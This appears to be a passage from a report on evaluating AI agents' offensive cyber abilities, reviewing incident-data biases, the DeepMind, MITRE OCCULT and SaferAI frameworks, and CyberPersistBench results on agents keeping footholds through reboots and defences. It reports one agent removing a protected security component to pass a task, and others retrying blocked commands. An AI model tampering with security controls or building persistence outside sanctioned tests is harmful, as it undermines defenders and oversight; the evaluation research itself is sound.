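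The events that contained several techniques look unusual. The software seen most often in them was Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool that was not among the top 50 in the full dataset. About 97% of them used the highest level of system privileges, compared with around 8% of all events. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because if 19% of events contained several techniques and nearly all of those had the highest privileges, the overall share should be at least 18%. A few tools or contributors may account for many of the patterns, and the figures should be treated with caution.

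To study the order in which intruders use techniques, Rahman, Wroblewski and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Temporal Attack Patterns from Cyberthreat Intelligence Reports*, labelled the techniques and their order in 94 reports, used these to train software, and ran it on 713 reports. They defined a pattern as two techniques that recur in the same time relation, such as phishing followed by running a malicious macro. They found 124 patterns in nine categories. The most prevalent category was tricking a user into running malicious code at the start of an attack, followed by getting past anti-malware software.

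Two-step patterns reveal little about an operation with dozens of steps. Rahman and colleagues also selected reports that described the attack in order, and these may well leave out dead ends. None of the three studies separates successful attempts from failed ones, so they can't show what intruders do after a failure, which a test of adaptation would need for comparison.

### What sensors miss

In Cyentia's comparison, 36% of techniques and 85% of sub-techniques appeared in none of the 22 sources. Some may be rare, but others are probably just hard to detect. Existing detection rules cover only a fraction of ATT&CK (*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, 2026). Incident responders and companies that manage clients' security reported two to three times as many techniques as other kinds of source, because they often reconstruct the whole attack.

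Better sensors can make it look as if intruders have changed their behaviour. Red Canary detected 850% more identity threats in 2025 than in 2024, and their share of all its detections rose from 20% to 53%. The company attributes this partly to wider use of identity security products and better detection of risky logins. That helps explain why cloud accounts rank first. Another reason is that nearly any malicious activity in the cloud requires an account.

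Scheduled tasks, by contrast, ranked first in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's previous data and then dropped out of the top fifteen. The Center's *Introduction* warns that such shifts may reflect defenders' ability to detect a technique more than intruders' use of it. Intruders were still using scheduled tasks, which Mandiant found in 11.2% of the 2025 intrusions it investigated.

Visibility is especially poor on network devices, where some of the most patient intruders hide. These devices often keep too little evidence for investigators to confirm a break-in, so counts may miss some of what intruders do there. Mandiant describes a Chinese espionage group, UNC5221, that broke into VPN devices in 2025, deliberately used methods there that leave nothing permanent behind, and cleaned up after itself. To secure long-term access, it moved to the systems that manage the victim's virtual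 machines and installed backdoors on those. A tally of persistence techniques would only partly capture this use of lateral movement to keep access.

### Where analysts disagree

Analysts who see the same action may label it differently. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes an intruder who logs in with a valid account and uses the scripting tool PowerShell to run a program. One analyst may record this as PowerShell and another as valid accounts. The Center's remedy is to record both, but software generated most of its labels and nobody checked them by hand.

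*Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) measured how well two researchers agreed when they labelled the techniques in summaries of 83 incidents. Their average agreement was 0.68 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is fairly good, but 49 of the 114 techniques fell short of the study's quality threshold of 0.7.

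*AnnoCTR* (2024) reports a worse result. Two annotators listed the techniques in each of nine documents, and their lists overlapped by 54% on average. At that rate, two lists of ten techniques would share about five. The second annotator had trained mainly on texts from another field, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Stricter rules seem to help, since *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports a kappa above 0.70 on both of its datasets. Techniques that a text implies without naming were among the most common causes of disagreement. For example, a report might mention that an intruder still had access after a restart but not explain how. One analyst would label a persistence technique and another would not, which affects counts of persistence techniques.

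### Which cases people write about

ATT&CK can include only techniques that somebody has detected and chosen to publish, a limit that *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) acknowledges in its own ATT&CK data. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) found that reports focus disproportionately on a few notorious groups. The average group in ATT&CK had 23 techniques and half the groups had 14 or fewer, while the North Korean group Lazarus had 92. A short list may mean that a group has few methods or that few people have written about it.

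ATT&CK's compilers also miss techniques in the reports they do use. Saha and colleagues extracted more technique labels from those reports than ATT&CK had recorded. They also found that 388 of ATT&CK's 839 techniques and sub-techniques were not linked to any group, although MITRE presumably added most of them because someone had seen them in use.

The type of source can change a ranking considerably. When Cyentia ranked the top ten techniques separately for different types of source, nine of the ten from public reporting were missing from all the other lists. Cyentia suspects that public accounts are too shallow to show what a forensic investigation would find.

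### What a high rank does not measure

A technique can be common because it is easy, because it works well or because defenders are good at spotting it. Remote services top Mandiant's lateral movement list, but using them may take only a stolen password. The BRICKSTORM backdoor appears in too few cases to affect a ranking much, but the intruders who used it stayed for more than a year on average. An agent could therefore master the ten most common techniques and still fail to keep access to a well-defended network.

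Skill may also lie mostly in how intruders combine techniques. Anthropic used ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer does. These are users of one company's models, and many may never have broken into anything. But if the conclusion also holds for intruders in general, technique counts omit the most important difference between them.

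The counts also don't measure harm. None of the 22 sources that Cyentia examined ranked techniques by financial loss, downtime or the number of stolen records, so a technique that appears in 1% of intrusions could cause much of the damage.

### The case for using the counts

Without counts, people have to judge which techniques are common from memory, which is biased. MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* argues that defenders should focus on the techniques that more adversaries use more often, rather than those that are new and interesting or come to mind easily. Test designers are also tempted to choose interesting techniques over common ones, because an ingenious exploit makes a more appealing task than an ordinary login.

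The counts are also more reliable where sources with different biases agree, because sensors, investigators and malware analysts are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way. Remote services are the most common lateral movement technique in Mandiant's intrusions, the Center's sightings, Cyentia's combined ranking and the lists that Rahman and Williams analysed. Running commands through a built-in interpreter ranks first or second overall in all four, and second in Picus's malware data.

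Splunk's *Zoom. Enhance!* pools M-Trends, Red Canary's reports, the Center's sightings and CISA's public alerts for 2020 to 2022. Pooling can reduce the influence of any one publisher, but it can't recover techniques that all of them miss, and it still combines counts made in different units.

The sources agree much less about how intruders keep access. External remote services, cloud accounts and automatic start at boot each lead one of the rankings, and the Center's top fifteen includes no persistence technique. The evidence is good enough to say that a test of lateral movement without ordinary remote logins would omit the most common method, but not to say that any one way of keeping access is typical.

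## Test designs that start from incident data

Records of real attacks can help an evaluator decide what to test, how much weight to give each result, and what a result would mean outside the laboratory. Google DeepMind, MITRE and the research organisation SaferAI have each published a design that uses such records in at least one of these ways. All three designs combine measurements of AI models with expert judgement, and where they cover keeping access, they rely mostly on judgement.

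### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (March 2025) propose measuring how far AI lowers the cost of an attack, since defenders can't tell how to respond from a high score on a hacking puzzle. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI is that it could make the expensive parts of an attack cheap enough for many more people to afford. Their method tracks what a set of typical attacks costs the attacker, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

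In the first of the framework's four stages, the team chose the attacks. They drew on a Google Threat Intelligence Group catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, Mandiant's incident data, and a public database of major cyber events. They looked for attacks that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven types: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a system with traffic), interception of communications, two kinds of attack on web applications, and attacks through previously unknown flaws.

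The 12,000 attempts are requests that attackers made to an AI model, not records of intrusions. In many of the examples, attackers asked for research on known flaws or help with scripts, and in one they asked for ideas for a publicity campaign. The attempts show where attackers wanted help before March 2025, but not whether the help worked or an attack followed.

The second stage is to find the bottlenecks, the parts of an attack that are hardest for the attacker. The team used the Cyberattack Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven phases. They drew a first list of bottlenecks from Mandiant's timelines of real breaches. For malware, the list includes keeping the program running through reboots and security scans. The team then asked experts to estimate what each phase costs.

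In the third stage, evaluators test a model on the bottlenecks, ideally in realistic networks with noisy data and active defences. They record how often the model succeeds, how long it takes compared with a person, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. In the fourth stage, they combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is meant to measure how much the model could reduce the cost of the attacks in the basket.

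### Why keeping access looks cheap

The cost estimates came from ten offensive security experts at Google. They considered thirteen famous attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet sabotage, the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They estimated how many days of work a median expert at Google would need to repeat each phase of an attack without AI tools, and the cost of equipment and other expenses. Two experts assessed each of seven attacks. One expert assessed each of the other six, and a second commented on the assessment.

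The team converted the days of work into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources for an attack.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious code) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% |
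| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation (planting software to keep access) | 2 | 3.2% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are apparently averages over all thirteen attacks. On these figures, an AI that halved the cost of weaponization would cut the cost of an attack by about 18% on average, while one that made installation free would cut it by only about 3%.

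Keeping access matters even if it takes little work. The survey counted days of work, and a backdoor can run for a year without anyone working on it. Installation cost about $8,300 on average, or roughly four working days at the assumed salary. That is little in a campaign that may last months, but an intruder can still get caught at that step.

The survey also provides little evidence about adaptation. The experts received detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done, so they were estimating what a known route required. They also estimated the least that a sophisticated attacker might need. This second estimate was meant to exclude the original attackers' errors. The Cyberattack Chain has no separate phase for lateral movement, so what it requires is counted across other phases.

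Thirteen attacks are also too few for stable averages, and the team selected them for their exceptional impact. Leaving out SolarWinds reduces the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500.

### Eleven challenges out of fifty

For the first round of tests, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished CTF challenges from Pattern Labs, the testing company now called Irregular. Each challenge covered at least one bottleneck skill. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, had 30 turns per challenge and could run one command per turn.

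The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both "strawman" challenges (which only check that a model can follow basic instructions), 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often made simple syntax errors or got stuck trying small variations of the same approach. The team concluded that the model could not give attackers any breakthrough capability.

The success rates varied a good deal by skill:

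- 40% in operational security, which includes avoiding detection and adapting
- 30% in developing malware
- 11% in gathering information
- 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities

The exact percentages fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges, which add up to 11 of 50.

From these results, Rodriguez and colleagues inferred that the model would be moderately effective at helping attackers keep access without being noticed. They also called persistence a neglected area in which AI shows significant potential. Six solved puzzles are thin evidence for that. The operational security challenges may have been easier, and the team suggests that they depended less on long sequences of perfect syntax. As in other CTFs, the challenges were scored only on whether the model found the flag.

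The benchmark also includes weights for particular techniques, based on how common they are in real attacks, but the published results are plain success rates. For the fourth stage, the team presented a chart of where costs might fall rather than a cost differential score for Gemini. The team measured the number of flags, and used judgement informed by incident data to set the difficulty levels, identify the bottlenecks and get from flags to attackers' costs.

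Google has since built a regular test on this framework, called the "key skills" benchmark. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the skills as reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the benchmark's first version, but none of the 13 challenges in the second version from start to finish. The March 2025 tests also had 12 hard challenges, and the older model solved one. If they are the same 12, Google's models went from solving one to solving 11 in eight months.

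Google stopped using its other cyber tests because they added little to this one. It still uses cost estimates to interpret the scores. One or two experts per attack estimated the cost of each phase of more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, and Google estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. It judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached an early-warning threshold but did not yet help enough with high-impact attacks to reach the critical level.

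Those scores are a year old and don't cover Google's newer models, such as Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on cybersecurity.

### OCCULT's questions and simulated networks

MITRE's evaluation framework draws on incidents through ATT&CK, the catalogue of what intruders have done, rather than through counts of how often they did it. In *OCCULT*, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) describe the framework as a way for security experts to write repeatable tests based on real attackers' tactics. They built three benchmarks as examples.

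One of them, the Threat Actor Competency Test, uses multiple-choice questions about offensive techniques. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 became the first model the team had seen answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. The test measures knowledge, so a model that scores well may know that intruders use scheduled tasks to keep access after a restart and still be unable to create one that works.

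OCCULT also includes tests in which a model acts as an attacker in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of a computer network. Kouremetis and colleagues found that models from the Llama and Mixtral families did markedly better than earlier ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, which is based on an interview with two of the developers, the simulation responds to commands as a real terminal would, and the developers record the agent's commands, tool use, reasoning and effects on the network. They can see whether the agent moves laterally, how it adapts over time and how visible its activity would be to defenders.

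These observations are much more relevant to persistence than a quiz score, but they depend on how faithfully the simulation copies a real system. A foothold can survive a simulated restart only if the designers modelled the mechanism that preserves it. The experts who write the scenarios also decide which attacks to represent and what counts as doing well.

Other papers describe OCCULT in very different ways. Rodriguez and colleagues call it a multiple-choice benchmark, while *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists it as a multi-agent benchmark of adaptability and emergent strategy. Anyone who cites an OCCULT score therefore needs to say which part of the benchmark it comes from, since the figure of over 90%, for example, is not evidence of adaptability.

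Evaluators can base a test more directly on an incident by copying the victim's network. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic modelled some of their test networks on past incidents, including the Equifax data breach.

### SaferAI's risk models

Even a score on a highly realistic test doesn't show how much damage an AI model would cause. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate that damage for nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They started with the seven attack types in Google DeepMind's framework but found that these don't describe whole attacks. Phishing, for example, is only one step in an attack.

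Each of their models multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had used a simpler version of this structure. In SaferAI's models, the probability of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each ATT&CK tactic that the attack requires, given that the previous tactic succeeded.

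Suppose an attack requires getting in (50% chance of success), keeping access (80%) and moving laterally (50%). The chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%. If AI raises the chance of moving laterally to 75%, the overall chance becomes 30%, and the expected loss rises by half even if the other numbers stay the same.

The team used incident data for the baseline, which represents attackers without useful AI. It took historical rates and case studies from government agencies, police, security companies and the press, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. Much of the data was already two or three years old, which the team considers partly an advantage because the data predates attackers' widespread use of AI.

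The researchers needed test scores to estimate the effect of AI. They considered 24 cyber benchmarks, including OCCULT's multiple-choice test, and rejected all but two, often because the questions were multiple-choice or another AI marked the answers. The remaining two were Cybench, which consists of 40 CTF challenges, and BountyBench, in which a model has to find, exploit or repair 40 real vulnerabilities. Neither is designed to test whether an agent can keep access or spread through a network, so someone has to judge how a score relates to those steps.

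For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, the estimates came from nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 whom the team had approached. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of the model's ten uncertain quantities at each of five levels of AI ability. For example, they estimated how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones. They gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their reasons with the others and then revised their answers. A computer then drew values at random from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of possible losses.

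This took so much of the experts' time that the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five experts, for the other eight scenarios. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare the two, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total losses, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

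With the AI available in October 2025, the models' loss estimates rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the simulated experts, which predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers and gave narrower ranges than the baseline. The fall for espionage is hard to believe, because a capable group could presumably stop using a tool that hindered it. This matters for the study of persistence because espionage is the scenario most like the long campaigns in Mandiant's records.

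The results for individual tactics are no firmer. The summary lists execution, impact and initial access as the tactics where AI helps attackers most, and the detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation (gaining higher permissions on a system). Neither list includes persistence, possibly because the team did not ask for new estimates where the baseline chance of success was already at least 85%. If they considered keeping access that easy in some scenario, the model could not show AI making it easier there.

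Recovery from failure is mostly counted within other estimates. Each tactic either succeeds or fails, and if a required tactic fails, the whole attack fails. An intruder may move laterally many times in one campaign, but the estimators must combine those moves into a single probability. A model can include a fallback as an alternative technique within a tactic. If an intruder has two independent methods that each work half the time, the chance that at least one works is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25, or 75%. But a failed first attempt may alert the defenders, making the second less likely to work than this calculation assumes.

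The benchmark scores are measured, and parts of the baseline rest on recorded incidents, but the effect of a given score on an attacker's chances is a guess by an expert or by an AI imitating one. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter and where experts disagree.

### No score for dwell time

None of these designs scores an agent against dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a network undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues used Mandiant's timelines to locate bottlenecks, not to set a target dwell time for agents. Their proposed speed measure compares how long an AI and a person take to finish a task, and their cost survey uses days of work, so neither measures dwell time.

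SaferAI's models don't include duration as a factor. A day-long intrusion and a year-long one differ in these models only if the estimators account for duration in the damage or the chance of success. OCCULT's records of how visible an agent is may come closest to a measure of duration, since visibility affects how soon a defender notices. But an evaluator would have to specify the defender to turn those records into a dwell time.

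### Whether past incidents should set the weights

Rodriguez et al. and Murray et al. both prioritize attacks that have been common in the past. One reason is that defenders have limited resources, so they gain more from learning that AI is good at an attack they are likely to face than at one nobody uses.

Past incidents also supply a baseline. To say that AI has doubled the number of successful attacks of some kind, an analyst needs to know how many there were before. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If this has never happened, the baseline is zero, and any multiple of it is still zero. The analyst would then have to guess the absolute number of future attacks, which is much harder to justify than a relative change.

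The quality of the records is a reason not to rely on them heavily. Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims may conceal attacks to protect their reputations. Weights taken from these records would also carry over the biases in technique counts.

Incident records also go out of date. The ransomware group Cl0p was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' files, but it increasingly just steals them. A test that weighted encryption heavily because of Cl0p's earlier attacks would overemphasize a step the group now often skips.

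AI could make this problem much worse by changing which techniques are worth using. Some techniques are rare because they take a lot of effort. Finding a previously unknown flaw, for instance, can take an expert months. Rodriguez and colleagues expect AI to change how much effort different phases take and attackers to adapt, so they intend to keep updating the basket. Suppose 90 of 100 past attacks used an easy technique and 10 used a hard one. If the weights follow these frequencies, an agent that can perform only the hard technique scores 10%, even though it might lead attackers to switch to that technique.

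Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts provides some evidence that attackers are already beginning to use AI in the later, more complex stages of an operation. Keeping access and moving laterally usually belong to those stages, so weights based on how attackers used AI in earlier years may understate both. However, the accounts are not a random sample, because Anthropic chose those with enough detail to analyse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) concludes from the same data that the range of an attacker's techniques is a poor guide to the danger. If so, a sum of weighted techniques could be misleading even with perfect weights.

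An alternative is to give more weight to tests of tasks where help from AI would make the most difference. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* recommends focusing on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise suggests that companies identify these bottlenecks. This approach depends less on past frequencies and more on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It doesn't solve the problem of entirely new attacks either. Murray and colleagues say those would need a different method from theirs.

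The choice of weights greatly affects how much keeping access counts toward the score. Weights based on the cost estimates of Google's experts would give installation about 3% of the score. Weights based on frequency would probably give it more, since about half of the lists of intruder behaviour that Rahman and Williams studied included a persistence technique. In a model like SaferAI's, the step's importance depends on how often intruders fail at it, but Murray and colleagues found that public data on the success rates of individual steps are rare.

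## Controlled tests of keeping access

Detailed success rates for AI agents exist for one step of an intrusion, keeping access. They come from CyberPersistBench, which Chen and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published in September 2026. The researchers call it the first benchmark devoted to this ability, although *AgentCyberRange* (2026) had already included machines that restart periodically during an attack.

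### What the agent has to build

In each of the 203 tasks, the agent gets a restricted account on a compromised machine and a small harmless program that stands in for a backdoor. Its goal is to keep that program running, or to keep a way of logging in, by using a system feature named in the task. The rules forbid exploiting further flaws, gaining higher privileges or moving to machines outside the task.

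The agent has at most 40 turns. It knows that its original access will disappear, but not exactly which checks will follow. It has stopped working by the time the disruptions begin, so the foothold has to survive unattended. In this respect the test is harder than a real intrusion, where the intruder could come back to repair a broken foothold, or open a backup channel as the intruders in the CISA case apparently did.

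The tasks fall into seven categories, according to what keeps the access alive:

- accounts and login credentials (25 tasks)
- background services that the operating system keeps running (24)
- scheduled tasks and programs triggered by events (27)
- programs that load automatically at startup or login (27)
- add-ons to server applications (46)
- tools that manage containers, which are lightweight isolated environments for running software (38)
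- hijacking the way a legitimate program finds the code it runs (16)

Chen and colleagues chose mechanisms that matter in real operations, respond differently to restarts and can be checked automatically. The overall score is the share of tasks solved, so add-ons to server applications count almost three times as much as hijacking, regardless of how often intruders use each.

The selection differs a good deal from the incident records. Of the top three persistence techniques on Mandiant's list, only account manipulation is among the twelve ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques to which Chen and colleagues map their tasks. The other two are external remote services and valid accounts. Leaving them out is reasonable because an intruder who uses them may just log in again with a stolen password, which takes little skill to set up. But without them, an agent's score is little evidence of whether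 it can return to a network using a password that nobody has changed, which is one of the easiest ways back in.

People wrote a reference solution for every task, with help from AI coding tools, and checked that it worked, so impossible tasks can't explain low scores. These solutions don't show how many tasks a skilled person would solve under the agent's limits, so the benchmark has no human score to compare with the agents' results.

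### Six levels of survival

CyberPersistBench records whether the agent still had access at the end and how far each attempt got, on a scale of six levels. Many tests of this kind would report only the first. If the task is to keep a program running as a background service, the evaluator checks at level 1 that the agent has written valid files. At level 2, it checks that the operating system has accepted and registered them, and at level 3, that the program runs under normal conditions.

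The disruptions begin at level 4, when the evaluator withdraws the agent's original access. At level 5, the evaluator kills the program or restarts the service that manages it. Level 6 is a reboot or its nearest equivalent. Most of the machines are containers, and for some of them the evaluator restarts or re-creates the container instead. The 36 Windows tasks run on full virtual machines, which the evaluator reboots.

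An attempt gets credit for a level only if it also passed all earlier levels. After each disruption, the evaluator checks for fresh evidence of access, either a new random value from the program or a successful login. To succeed overall, the agent must also leave the machine unharmed, which includes not creating duplicate or conflicting processes.

These rules make false successes unlikely, but they may count some real successes as failures. In one task that Chen and colleagues describe, level 1 requires a particular identification label, a dedicated user account and a logging component. An agent that built a working foothold without the label would fail level 1 and get no credit for anything it did afterwards. Such requirements are useful for automatic marking, but a real intruder would have no reason to care about the label.

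### Where GPT-5.6 Sol failed

All five models ran on the same plain scaffold with three attempts per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best. The table converts GPT-5.6 Sol's published percentages into task counts. For each stage, the last column gives the share of tasks that passed it among those that had passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Tasks passed | Share of all 203 | Share of those that passed the previous stage |
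|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: valid files | 152 | 74.9% | 75% |
| Level 2: registered with the system | 114 | 56.2% | 75% |
| Level 3: runs normally | 98 | 48.3% | 86% |
| Level 4: survives loss of original access | 94 | 46.3% | 96% |
| Level 5: survives restarts of programs and services | 93 | 45.8% | 99% |
| Level 6: survives a reboot or equivalent | 91 | 44.8% | 98% |
| Success, with the machine unharmed | 86 | 42.4% | 95% |

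In 105 of the 117 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it never had a foothold that worked even under normal conditions. Once it had one, the disruptions rarely destroyed it. It reached level 3 on 98 tasks and also passed level 6 on 91 of them, or about 93%.

That 93% is a share of tasks, not individual footholds. A task passes a level if any of its three attempts reached it, so it counts as a survival even if two of the agent's three footholds were lost in the reboot. The survival rate for a single foothold may therefore be lower, which matters to an intruder who gets only one chance.

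The other models had similar survival rates, between 92% and 97%. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that solved the fewest tasks overall, had the highest rate, with footholds that lasted to level 6 on 57 of 59 tasks. The rates are probably similar because survival after set-up depends mostly on the operating system, which normally restarts a correctly registered service after a reboot. The later levels are still necessary, since without them a program that was merely left running would pass, but they hardly distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

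Chen and colleagues identify the step from level 1 to level 2 as the bottleneck. The models can often write valid configuration files, perhaps because their training data included so many, but fail to get the operating system to adopt them. That requires interacting with the system, for example by reloading a service or resolving a permissions conflict. Between 11.8% and 22.7% of tasks failed at this step, depending on the model and scaffold.

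The published figures only partly support this. In seven of the eight combinations of model and scaffold, more tasks failed at level 1 than between levels 1 and 2. Kimi K2.6 failed to produce valid files in 52.2% of tasks and lost only another 11.8% at registration. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, registration was no harder than producing valid files, with a quarter of the remaining tasks failing at each step. Registration is the largest drop between two levels, but many tasks fail before reaching level 1.

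The 40-turn limit may explain some of these early failures. In one failed run, Kimi K2.6 found the right part of the system but was still looking for more information when it reached the limit, and it had not written any files. Since scores tend to rise with the budget, the results are probably a lower bound on what the five models could do.

GPT-5.6 Sol lost few successes by damaging the machine. It met the requirement to leave the machine unharmed in 77.8% of tasks, so it failed in about 45. But a foothold passed level 6 without counting as a success in only five tasks. Most of the damage therefore occurred in tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Those failed attempts might harm a real intruder most, since a broken service is likely to bring an administrator to the machine.

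### How the models and scaffolds compare

The five models succeeded in 27.6% to 42.4% of the core tasks on the plain scaffold. The table also includes their results with defences and on several machines.

| Model | 203 core tasks | 128 tasks, defences off | Same 128 tasks, defences on | 65 multi-host tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.4% | 40.6% | 13.3% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.4% | 33.6% | 8.6% | 18.5% |
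| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 37.9% | 40.6% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.5% | 34.4% | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27.6% | 18.8% | 5.5% | 10.8% |

Only four tasks separate GPT-5.6 Sol from Claude Sonnet 5 in the core test, too few to say which is better. The ranking also changes between columns. Claude Sonnet 5 is second on the core tasks but fourth with defences on. GLM-5.2 is fourth on the core tasks but almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol on several machines.

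More elaborate scaffolds raised the scores only slightly. GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex had the highest rate in the study, 44.8%, excluding blocked tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code solved 43.7% of tasks, excluding six that were blocked. Counting those six as failures lowers its rate to 42.4%, still above its 40.4% on the plain scaffold.

Claude Code helped much more with the first level than with the final result. With it, Claude Sonnet 5 produced valid files in 155 tasks instead of 126, but solved only four more tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to coding scaffolds being built to find and write files, rather than to get an unfamiliar operating system to accept them.

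The type of mechanism made a larger difference than the scaffold. The models' average success rate was between 40.0% and 47.5% in four of the seven categories (accounts, services, add-ons and automatic loading), but 19.2% for scheduled tasks and event triggers and 16.3% for hijacking. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.3% of the service tasks and Kimi K2.6 solved 29.2%, but both solved only 12.5% of the tasks that involved hijacking the libraries a program loads.

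Chen and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the pattern. An agent that sets up a service can see at once whether the service has started and, if it hasn't, read the error message. A scheduled task may not run until later, and a hijacked program may give no sign of what went wrong, so the agent has less to learn from.

Operating system doesn't explain the gap between scheduled triggers and automatic loading. Each category has 27 tasks, 12 of them on Windows, yet the models did about twice as well on automatic loading. This makes the feedback explanation more plausible but does not establish it, because scheduled triggers may also be harder in other ways. A proper test would vary the feedback and keep the task the same.

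The weakness matters because intruders often use scheduled tasks, as they did in the CISA case.

### When the machine refuses

For 128 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues also ran a version with "native" defences, which are security controls built into the software that administrators can switch on. In 73 of these tasks, the system installs or loads only software with a valid cryptographic signature. Others restrict what a cluster of containers may run, or allow logins only under rules set by a central authority.

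Every model lost between two thirds and three quarters of its successes. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52 tasks to 17, and Kimi K2.6 from 24 to 7. Kimi's loss was smaller in percentage points (13.3, against 27.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol) only because it started with fewer successes.

The agents mostly failed to recognise what had stopped them. Chen and colleagues report that the agents often treated a refusal by a security policy as an ordinary error and repeated the blocked command with small changes. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to install the same service four times and got the same refusal each time. The agents rarely looked for another way to keep access, but each task named the mechanism to use, which left them little room to try others.

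Some successes came from removing the defence. In one, GLM-5.2 replaced a protected part of the system, and the evaluator recorded the tampering but still counted the task as solved. That is reasonable for a test of whether access survives, but in a monitored network, tampering with a security control could itself alert defenders.

A score of 13.3% is hard to judge because some of the 128 tasks may have no solution with their defences on. A signature check that works properly, for example, should stop anyone who lacks the key, however skilled. The reference solutions show only that people can solve the core tasks. If some defended tasks are unsolvable, the agents did better on the solvable ones than the percentages suggest. The comparison with and without defences is therefore more useful than the absolute scores, and it shows that much of the agents' success depended on permissive settings.

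### Footholds on several machines

Another 65 tasks require the agent to set up access on other machines that it can't reach directly. It must go through management tools or relays that the task provides, often using credentials that work only once or for a limited time. These tasks test whether the agent can manage several footholds at once. They only partly test lateral movement, because the agent doesn't have to break into the other machines.

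Agents often carried out installation steps on some of a task's target machines but not all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out these steps on at least one target in 42 of the 65 tasks and on every target in 22, and it succeeded in 19 of those 22. DeepSeek-V4-pro carried them out on at least one target in 44 tasks and on every target in 15, and it succeeded in 11.

Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports a similar problem from a review of 111 studies of agents in penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system. The review found that agents lose track of credentials, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack. This would explain many of the multi-host failures, since one lost or expired credential can block access to every machine further along the chain. But the agents also had to adapt the set-up to each machine, and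 the overall results don't separate the two problems.

The two best models did well on different tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 40.0% of the tasks in which a central tool manages the machines, while GLM-5.2 solved 22.5%. On tasks with a chain of relays, GLM-5.2 solved 46.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 13.3%. These percentages are consistent with totals of 40 and 15 tasks respectively, so the second gap amounts to only five tasks. The models again did worst on scheduled and event triggers. GLM-5.2 solved one of these 11 tasks, and the other four models solved none.

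### A reboot is not four months

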